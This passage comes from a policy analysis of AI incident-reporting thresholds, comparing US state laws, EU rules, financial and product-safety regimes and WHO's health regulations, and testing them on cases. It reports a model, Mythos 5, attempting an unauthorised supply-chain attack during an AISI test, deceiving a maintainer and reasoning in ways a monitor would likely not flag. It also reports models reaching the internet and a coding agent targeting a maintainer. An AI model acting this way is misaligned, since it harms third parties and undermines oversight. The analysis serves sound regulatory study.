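The EU's AI Act has a broader list. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
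- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death can qualify without any loss of control or stolen weights. However, the Act counts disruption to infrastructure only once it is irreversible, even though irreversibility is a reason to act before the damage is done. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid for a day might not qualify on this ground, although it could if someone died as a result.

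Article 73 applies the definition to high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as some used in hiring or in medical devices. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

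General-purpose models come under a separate provision, Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. These match the deadlines in Article 73, but the code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying out its own weights. This requirement applies even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the three state laws have no pre-harm trigger for weight theft.

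### What each event sets off

| Rule | What counts before death, injury or damage | Main deadline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Deception of the developer | 15 days | A report, which the state reviews |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Deception of the developer | 72 hours | A report, which the state reviews |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Deception of the developer | 72 hours | A report, which the state reviews |
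| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | A breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 to 15 days | A report, an investigation and corrective action |
| **EU code of practice** | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | A report and follow-up reports |

In the three states, an incident leads mainly to reporting and review. Officials review the developer's report and may pass it to other parts of government. Each state will also publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year, but no number of incidents triggers further duties. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later violation. Because these fines are for failing to report, a company that reports a disaster on time has met its reporting duty.

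State law can require new safeguards indirectly. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a company commits in its framework to suspending a model after a loss of control, breaking that commitment violates the law. A company with a vaguer framework has more freedom, so the strictness of the response depends largely on what each developer has chosen to promise.

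Article 73 goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to investigate after reporting, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also inform the authorities before making changes to the system that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing a dangerous system from the market. The code of practice is milder, but it treats serious incidents and near misses as possible grounds for a company to reassess its framework. This is closer to what the July test calls for, because a company can learn as much about a model from a near miss as from a disaster.

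Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models, which the reporting rules in the three states do not. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release whether or not there had been an incident, so it would avoid the problem of choosing which event should count. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the July case because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bills would go further than state law mostly by checking models in advance or assigning liability, rather than by requiring new safeguards after a single incident.

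### Applying the definitions to the July test

SB 53 was in force when Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project. Assuming the model exceeds the law's compute threshold, Anthropic would have had to report the attack if it was a critical safety incident. This holds even though AISI ran the test, because a developer must report any such incident that pertains to one of its frontier models.

The first kind of incident does not apply, since nobody stole or tampered with the model's weights. The second comes closer. The model attempted a cyberattack, arguably without meaningful human oversight, since nobody was watching in real time. But the attack failed, and no catastrophe followed. The third kind does not apply because nobody died or was injured. Whether anyone lost control is debatable, since AISI did not know for up to three days what the agents were doing but stopped them within an hour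 of finding out.

The fourth kind requires no injury, and Mythos 5 certainly used deception. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, since AISI designed the test to measure hacking ability. However, the deception must be against the developer and subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring, whereas Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and other people on GitHub.

On the most natural reading, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the attack, and the New York and Illinois laws would not have required it either, had they been in force. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the targets were simulated. They report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in the earlier PyPI incident, because similar reasoning made it look acceptable. A lawyer could claim that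 such reasoning subverts monitoring, but a bad argument that happens to reassure a monitor is not obviously a deceptive technique against the developer.

European rules give a similar result. Article 73 does not apply because Mythos 5 was not operating as a high-risk system on the EU market. Under the code of practice, the nearest category is a serious cybersecurity breach, but the maintainer rejected the code before it could breach anything. The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment fit this category better because the models got into other people's systems. The July attack looks like a near miss, which could be a reason to reassess the risk but does not by itself require an incident report.

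AISI published its account anyway, on 4 August, a week after discovering the attack. In October, AISI (2026) still described the attack as a serious incident, although it had caused no real-world harm. A company with more to lose from publicity might not have disclosed it, and these definitions would probably have allowed that.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

The July case supports a common objection to the state laws, that a rule requiring confirmed death or damage takes effect too late. Weight theft is the clearest example. Suppose thieves copy a dangerous model in March and use it in an attack that injures people in November. Under the first category, the developer has nothing to report until November, and even then someone has to connect the injuries to the stolen model. By then, other groups may have copies. Such a rule has a single-event threshold but loses the main advantage of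 one, which is early action.

California's legislators chose this limit deliberately. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments restricted some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". There is a reasonable case for this, because a death is easier to verify than a danger and officials receive fewer reports. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but a quarterly summary is a poor substitute for prompt notice that someone has stolen a model.

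The opposite objection is that, without a harm condition, the rule will apply to trivial events. Anthropic's initial scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. A second scan of these found only the four incidents already known. A rule that required a report whenever a model under test showed signs of reaching the internet would produce millions of reports of harmless cases alongside those four.

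A better rule could cover any attempt by a frontier model to attack real people or systems without authorisation, if success would have caused serious harm. The supply-chain attack would qualify even though it failed. Downloading an ordinary software tool would not, nor would merely leaving a message for other agents on a public website. Criminal law treats attempts similarly, but this rule would not depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a model.

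The rule would lose some of the clarity that makes single-event thresholds attractive, because people can disagree about how much harm a failed attack would have caused. SB 53 already has this problem in its fourth category, where a developer must judge whether deception demonstrates "materially increased" risk. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by naming events that always count, much as the World Health Organization does with smallpox. Weight theft and attempted supply-chain attacks are good candidates, since both can cause widespread harm before anyone has measured it. Less familiar events would still need a general test of severity.

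The consequences could then increase as the evidence improves. Within 72 hours, a developer might have to report the event, preserve the transcripts and stop any similar tests. It might then have to replay the incident, check its other models for the same behaviour and search past tests for missed cases. AISI and Anthropic did much of this voluntarily after July. A longer suspension or new safeguards would depend on what the investigation found. A regulator would therefore not have to infer a general danger from one run, or wait for a second attack before requiring an investigation.

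## The case for counting events together

Much of the harm AI already does comes from incidents that are minor individually but add up to severe harm. If a regulator assesses incidents one at a time, none may be serious enough to act on, however many there are. Supporters of cumulative thresholds also argue that a single bad event may be due to chance, and that a heavy duty, such as redesigning or withdrawing a product, should require a pattern of incidents.

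### Thousands of images an hour

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, calculated the figure from 24 hours of the account's posts on 5 and 6 January 2026. Other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to a longer version of the article in The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

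*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the 6,700 as non-consensual images per hour at the peak and credits the figure to the research group AI Forensics. But the figure is Oh's, and it is an average for one day. Oh's category is also based on what an image shows, so it doesn't establish whether the person in it consented.

Other estimates of the peak are higher. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images in 11 days.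 That included more than 23,000 images of children, extrapolated from 101 in a sample of 20,000. SpaceDaily notes that the group did not say how many of the images were made without consent.

Each image looked like one user's misconduct when considered alone. Elon Musk, who owns X, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. One woman reported altered pictures of herself and received no reply. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation of its rules. Considered together, the images suggested that the cause was a free tool with few limits and a built-in audience, and changing the product reduced the number of images. On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users, and the following week it said it would block requests to put real people in revealing clothing.

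The choice of what to count would have mattered a great deal. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a sample of images from 25 December to 1 January, so the share was already high when the surge began. The number of images then rose about fourteenfold. A threshold based on the number would have been met quickly, but one based on the share might hardly have reflected the increase. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). People could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app, so anyone who counted only the public posts would have concluded too early that the problem was nearly over.

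Grok is a strong case for counting events together, though single images also matter. A sexualised image of a child calls for action regardless of the total, and a single fake can do lasting damage to the person it depicts. The total is most useful for deciding whether the company must change the product as well as remove the image.

### What the ChatGPT figures measure

The second case has no surge and no obvious starting date. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT conversations contain signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

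| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| **Suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Gomez and colleagues put the 0.07% at about 500,000 people, which implies roughly 700 million weekly users. They describe this group as showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but OpenAI estimated suicidal intent separately, at 0.15%. With the same number of users, that would be more than a million people a week. The three rows cannot be added together because some users show more than one sign.

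None of these figures shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some of these users may have received good advice. The number of bad responses would be a better basis for a threshold. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% both in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot work out how many bad responses remained.

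Even so, the figures show why single-event thresholds are a poor fit for a standing harm, which continues at a low level across many people with no single event that starts it. A regulator who investigated one death after a conversation with ChatGPT would still need to compare many conversations to learn whether the chatbot usually made such crises better or worse.

### Chance and pattern

A system that works about as well as anyone can expect will still produce some bad events. Suppose a chatbot used by millions of people leads to an average of two serious, independent complaints a month. At least one will arrive in about 86% of months. If a single complaint required a redesign, the company would almost always be redesigning a product that had not become worse. Seven or more complaints in a month would happen by chance only about once in 220 months.

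The calculation needs a known average, which regulators rarely have for a new technology. It is also unreliable when events influence each other. A newspaper story about one complaint can prompt ten more people to complain, which raises the total even though the chatbot has not changed. Chance is also a weak excuse for events that should never happen, such as the theft of model weights.

For common, less severe harms, a pattern of incidents gives the regulator a firmer basis than a single incident for a burdensome order, such as one to withdraw a feature that also helps many users.

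### Repeated failures in European finance

Financial regulators have written detailed rules of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major technology failures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out what counts as major.

The incident must first affect critical services. It is then major if someone has broken into the firm's systems maliciously and data loss may result. Otherwise, it must meet at least two of six thresholds:

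- It affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients. Similar limits apply to transactions and to other financial firms.
- It damages the firm's reputation, for which media coverage is enough.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or takes down a service that supports a critical function for more than two hours.
- It has an impact in at least two EU countries.
- It affects data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with the law.
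- It costs more than €100,000.

A firm must treat incidents that individually fall short of the criteria above as one major incident if they collectively meet those criteria, have happened at least twice within six months, and have the same apparent root cause. Firms must check for this every month, although the smallest are exempt. They report the incidents in aggregated form, under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025).

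A faulty update might stop a bank's payments for 90 minutes in March, costing it €60,000, and the same fault might return in June for another 90 minutes, costing €70,000. Neither outage passes the two-hour or €100,000 threshold. Together they last three hours and cost €130,000, which passes both, so the bank must report them as one major incident.

The Commission's reason for the rule is that repeated incidents with a similar cause can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. The bank's second outage showed that it had not fixed the fault behind the first. The EU applies the same three-part test in its cybersecurity law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Article 4 Recurring incidents*, 2024).

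Two features of the rule would transfer well to AI. The root cause only has to be apparent, so a firm cannot avoid reporting by leaving its diagnosis unfinished. The rule also adds up the severity of events as well as counting them, so two events can be enough. With a similar provision, California's SB 53 could count together two cyberattacks that each killed 30 people through the same flaw in a model. Unlike the accumulation of events doctrine, such a provision would not require coordination between attackers.

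### Three lawsuits in two years

American product safety law has a simpler rule, based on a fixed number of lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over one product model end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. Each lawsuit must concern a death or a grievous injury, such as an amputation or a severe burn. The manufacturer must report within 30 days after the third case ends, and must also report any further cases in the same period. The report is not an admission that the product is dangerous.

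In *Consumer Product Manufacturers*, the trial lawyer Jonathan Judge (2021) writes that Congress added the rule in 1990 out of concern that companies were reporting too few hazards. Companies already had to report defects and unreasonable risks, but it is much easier to dispute what is unreasonable than whether a company has settled three cases. Judge describes the rule as a backup for the general duty, and thinks that a series of cases that meets it would usually have been reportable anyway.

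This rule is clear, but its two-year periods are fixed, each beginning on 1 January of an odd-numbered year. A company that settles two cases in December 2026 and two more in January 2027 would not have to report any of them under this rule, although three settlements in that same January would require a report. A rolling window, like the six months in DORA, avoids this problem.

A lawsuit can also take years, so the rule can take effect long after the injuries. For AI, the definition of "model" would be a bigger problem. The statute treats products as different models if they differ in ways that could affect safety, such as their design or warnings. That works for a heater that stays on sale for years, but an AI company may update a chatbot every few weeks. If each update started a new count, the total might never reach three. A similar rule for AI would have to combine the counts for all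 versions of a product unless the company could show that an update had removed the cause of the harm. Companies could still try to split incidents in other ways.

### The Bank of England's tolerances

The Bank of England's rules are an indirect precedent for counting events together. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to set an impact tolerance for every important service. This is the maximum disruption the firm could tolerate, measured in time and, where useful, in other units such as the number of failed transactions. To set it, a firm assumes the service has failed and estimates how long the failure could last before endangering the firm, its policyholders or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability. If the answer is five days, the tolerance must be shorter than five days.

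Gomez and colleagues cite these tolerances as a model for monitoring AI harms. However, the Authority tells firms to ignore how often disruptions are likely to occur and to limit the impact of a single one. Because the tolerance applies to each outage separately, a bank with a tolerance of 24 hours could have a 20-hour outage every month without exceeding it. AI regulators can still borrow the practice of deciding in advance, and in numbers, how much harm is too much.

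The Bank of England's new reporting rules come closer to counting events together. From 18 March 2027, an incident can be one event or "a series of linked events", under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026). The links can include a shared root cause or a cumulative impact. Near misses remain outside the rules, so a series of them would not require a report.

### Monitoring a standing harm

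For an ongoing harm, a threshold based on whether the harm exists is either always met or set so high that the harm doesn't trigger it. Tolerance-based monitoring instead tracks abnormal changes in the harm. Banks already treat fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a limit.

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies and regulators first agree on categories of harm. Companies would then measure those categories continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, and tolerances would be set only after that. Agreeing on categories comes first because companies currently measure different things. OpenAI looks for signs of psychosis and mania, while Anthropic has studied conversations with its Claude models for "disempowerment potential". Anthropic found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the rate rose between late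 2024 and late 2025. The two companies' categories overlap, but nobody can add the counts together or use them to tell which company's chatbot is doing worse.

An invented example shows how the method could work. A chatbot has 20 million conversations a week. Every week, reviewers check a random sample of 100,000 and count those in which the chatbot encourages a delusion. Over three months they find an average of 50, which becomes the baseline. The regulator then sets three tolerances:

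- 75 or more in one week
- more than 60 in each of four consecutive weeks
- an average above 50 over any later six-month period, once the company has had time to make improvements.

If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce 75 or more less than once in 1,000 weeks. It will produce more than 60 in about 7% of weeks, but the odds of that happening in every week of a given four-week run are roughly 1 in 37,000.

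The company now updates the chatbot to make it friendlier. The next four weekly counts are 64, 66, 63 and 67. None would justify much concern alone, but together they meet the second tolerance, so the company must investigate the update and reverse it if necessary. The average has risen by 15 per 100,000 conversations, which means about 3,000 more harmful conversations a week. About 12,000 extra harmful conversations have occurred by the time the company has to act. That delay may be acceptable for conversations that do limited damage. Requiring a shorter run of weeks would reduce the delay but cause more false alarms.

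The regulator should also monitor the total, because a rate alone would miss a surge in use like the one at Grok.

Measurement is harder in practice because classifiers, rather than people, would have to search most conversations. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false flags per million users. This makes the absolute number unreliable, but a change in it can still be informative if the classifier's error rate stays the same. OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A company that replaces its classifier would need to run the old and new ones side by side for a while to tell whether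 a change in the number reflects a change in harm or only the new classifier.

The method also suits things other than harm. Anthropic's threshold for AI progress, for instance, compares the current pace with that of 2018–2024.

### How quickly a total can respond

The most serious objection is that counting is too slow for catastrophic harm. The example of stolen weights shows that this is correct, so the case for counting covers only lesser harms. For these, the delay depends on how fast events accumulate and how often someone checks. Grok went from an average of about 35,000 images a day to almost 490,000. A daily count could have revealed the change almost at once, whereas a monthly check like the one in DORA might have come after X had restricted the tool. Regulators can also be slow after the facts are known. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle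 (2026) points out that the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect only in December 2026, and asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the existing ones. Part of the answer is that a total achieves little unless it triggers a specific duty with a deadline.

### When the baseline is already too high

Baselines can also make existing harm look normal. In the invented example, 50 cases per 100,000 amount to 10,000 harmful conversations a week, and the company has no duty to escalate as long as the number stays at that level. A company that measured its baseline during a bad period could have even more harmful cases before it had to escalate. If X had set a baseline from Grok's images in the last week of December 2025, when about half showed people in minimal attire, it would have treated that share as normal.

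A moving baseline is worse because it goes up with the harm. Suppose a company must escalate when harm rises 10% above the previous month's level. If harm grows by 2% every month, the company never reaches the threshold, yet after a year the harm is 27% higher.

Regulators can reduce the problem by setting a fixed baseline and lowering it whenever a company shows it can do better. If an update halves the rate of bad responses, the old rate should no longer be acceptable. They can also set an upper limit based on what people should have to tolerate, as the Bank of England does for disruption, regardless of how the product currently performs. Somebody still has to choose that limit, and Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and continuous data, developers will in effect choose their own baselines.

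### Harm that no single company causes

A count can include only the events that the person counting can see. If three companies must each escalate at 100 harmful conversations in a sample, and each finds 60, none of them escalates, even though the total is 180. A regulator could add the counts together, but it would need common categories and a legal right to the data because, as Gomez and colleagues note, developers have the least incentive to report.

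Interacting AI systems are a harder case, because every system may be working as its owner intended. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement between the sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responded to each other's trades and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. The article criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act for assuming that one system would cause an incident through one occurrence.

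A root-cause rule like DORA's would not help much with fuel prices, since no single piece of software had a fault. The regulator would have to measure the outcome, such as the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, and investigate when it widened abnormally. In a crash that lasts minutes, only an automatic halt to trading would be fast enough.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into tasks that each looked innocent and gave them to Claude. The events in this case are easier to count together because one group was behind them all. A company can look for connections between requests from the same account or group, although an attacker who used several companies' models would be harder to trace. The article calls for confidential channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, which would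 help where no company can see the whole pattern.

Even with a perfect count, regulators must still decide who has to act. If one company's chatbot exceeds a tolerance, that company clearly has to fix it. If ten sellers' algorithms together raise the price of fuel, a regulator could require all ten to change their software, even though some may have contributed almost nothing. It would be fairer to first require all ten to hand over their pricing data, then impose heavier duties only on those whose algorithms are found to have driven the increase.

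## The case for combining the two

Waiting for incidents to add up to a threshold could be disastrous when someone steals a model's weights, but assessing incidents one at a time can hide the combined harm of thousands of abusive images. A combined rule tries to avoid both problems by escalating at once for a short list of events and having officials or companies assess every other incident both alone and as part of a possible pattern.

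The main argument for combining the thresholds is that nobody knows in advance which kind of danger a new AI system will create. With both in force, a danger goes unnoticed only if it stays below both. But using both also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each threshold has a 10% chance of producing one in a given year, independently of the other, the chance of at least one is 19% (1 − 0.9²). The design therefore works best if crossing either threshold first leads to something mild, such as a report, and heavier duties depend on a further decision.

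### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, have combined the two designs for almost two decades. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), names four diseases that a country must report after a single case: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

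- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real risk that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Otherwise it does not notify, but officials reassess when they learn more. A few cases of cholera in a country where the disease is common might get four noes. The same number in a country that had eliminated cholera would be unexpected, which is one yes. If one patient had just returned from abroad, there might also be a risk of international spread, which would be a second yes.

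Amendments adopted in 2024 direct countries to apply the questions particularly to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, which is how Covid-19 first appeared. They also add a third level of alarm above the existing two.

| Level | Who decides | What meets the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | The country | One case of a listed disease, or two yeses | A report to WHO and continuing updates |
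| **International emergency** | WHO's Director-General | An extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through spread and may need a coordinated response | Non-binding recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed |
| **Pandemic emergency** | WHO's Director-General | An international emergency that also meets four further conditions | The same kinds of recommendations and help |

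A communicable disease must meet four conditions to count as a pandemic emergency. It must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments. For the first three, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General need not wait for the damage to occur.

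The country that has the information reports it under a low threshold, but the WHO Director-General decides whether there is an emergency. The Director-General consults the country first. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General can decide without the country's agreement, after hearing the views of a committee of experts. This avoids a weakness of the law of armed conflict, where the parties classify their own conflicts.

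In May 2026 WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but not a pandemic emergency. *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (WHO, 2026) lists only eight confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Uganda. The decision also drew on 246 suspected cases, unusual clusters of deaths and the high share of samples that tested positive, which together suggested a much larger outbreak. This pattern was enough to raise the alarm early, but the alarm did not contain the disease. By 17 November countries had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

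The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States and a few other countries formally rejected them, mainly to protect their sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. A similar system for AI would be much weaker without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

### Testing the two-out-of-four rule

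The evidence on how the four questions perform is unusually good. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) applied them to 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance. One investigator answered the questions using only the information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

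The rule caught 44 of the 46 events that warranted a report. It would also have led countries to report 80 of the 129 that did not, so nearly two-thirds of all reports would have been false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable because missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than sending an unnecessary report. They warn that the false alarms could become a problem if countries used the procedure much more often.

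### Eight criteria for AI incidents

The procedure that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI incidents works in a similar way. To design it, they began with 27 possible factors and kept those that recur in existing rules, matter to the decision and are practical to assess. They left out intent, partly because investigators can rarely establish it early on. Assessors go through the remaining eight criteria in order:

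1. Causation: was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Scope: does the incident fall under an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military AI?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern detection: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them as one cluster.
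5. Harm: what kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Cross-border spread: does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did an incident that almost caused harm reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments coordinate a response, "alert" means they share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response follows. An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. Near misses lead to an alert, as do less severe incidents that matter to other countries.

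The third criterion is stricter than its medical precedent. A single case of smallpox obliges a country to notify WHO, but the Director-General still has to decide whether there is an emergency. Under the AI procedure, one theft of model weights leads straight to international coordination.

### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria with a walkthrough, a method based on the exercises security teams use to rehearse responses to cyberattacks. For each of ten incidents, they asked whether the procedure would have led to escalation, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected or the data developers could provide, to see what would change the outcome.

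| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users create sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Large numbers of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network of websites plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
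| Researchers enter an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targets a maintainer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |

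The Moltbook case shows why near misses should have their own criterion. In less than three minutes, the researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to a service. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, but criminals with the same access could have caused harm at Level 4 or 5. Aviation investigators already study near misses under a no-blame principle. The failed supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026 would probably lead to an alert as well, because it exposed a weakness that researchers then found in other models.

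### The deepfakes and the ricin plot

The Grok images meet the first two criteria, because an AI tool made them and no exclusion applies, but they do not meet the third. Under the fourth, assessors group the images into one cluster, even though thousands of users acted without coordination. Assessors then rate the cluster under the fifth criterion, where a single image would score only 2 or 3.

The paper is inconsistent about the severity of the images case. It puts the combined harm at Level 4 or 5 and states that the case escalated on severity, but it also reports that the images did not reach Level 4 in any category when assessed against the scale's numerical descriptions. They scored Level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no way to add categories together. The psychological harm case has the same problem. Applied strictly, the rule would have produced at most an alert in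 both cases, unless irreversibility alone can lead to escalation, which the paper suggests but does not include in its rule for outcomes.

Escalating the deepfakes was still sensible, given how seriously regulators took them. The scale is at fault because it doesn't adequately describe distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. One solution would be to borrow WHO's rule and escalate when harm reaches Level 3 in any two categories. That would cover both cases but cause more false alarms. Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the severity rating when the victims are especially vulnerable, such as children or people who already have psychosis.

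The ricin case appears not to have passed the first criterion. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. If a chatbot had given expert-level help, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation. Discarding the case is reasonable if AI played no part, but risky if investigators have not yet checked. A discarded case also never reaches the near-miss criterion at the end. WHO's procedure handles such uncertainty better, because a country reassesses an event when it learns more and should consult WHO in the meantime. An AI regulator could keep the case open and ask developers to search their records for the suspects' conversations.

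### Why existing rules miss incidents

From these cases, Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that lead to missed alarms.

Some rules require confirmed harm before obligations escalate, even when waiting is dangerous. The paper proposes allowing escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the event and its effects. The theft of model weights meets all three conditions.

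Other rules assess incidents only individually. California's SB 53, which uses the phrase "single incident", is the clearest example. The deepfakes show that such a rule can miss harm that builds up across incidents.

A threshold can also be too hard to apply. To use the EU's category for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident happens. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to measure but exclude harms below them, which could include a breach that caused psychological harm to some of 10,000 affected users.

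Finally, rules built around separate events do not suit ongoing harms. The paper acknowledges this flaw in its own procedure. People use ChatGPT all over the world, so its effects on mental health would always meet the criterion for cross-border spread. For such cases, the paper proposes tolerance-based monitoring instead. A combined rule therefore needs a list of urgent events, a way to group related incidents, and a baseline for ongoing harms.

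### How strong the evidence is

The ten cases are useful for finding faults in the procedure, but they cannot show how often it would be right. The authors wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, and nobody independent decided which incidents should have escalated. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Much depends on interpretation. For example, they report that the espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although espionage does not obviously meet any of the three conditions in the third criterion.

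The sample is also small and somewhat repetitive. The two cases of Russian disinformation share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. Nearly all the incidents were prominent, so the test provides little evidence of how many trivial ones the procedure would escalate. The study of WHO's rule, by contrast, measured false alarms because it included 129 events that turned out not to be of international concern.

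Researchers could test the AI criteria in the same way. One group would apply them to a few hundred recorded incidents, including minor ones, using only what was known at the time. A separate panel would then judge which incidents had needed an international response. Until someone does this, the case for combining the two designs rests mainly on reasoning and on experience from public health.

### Complexity and discretion

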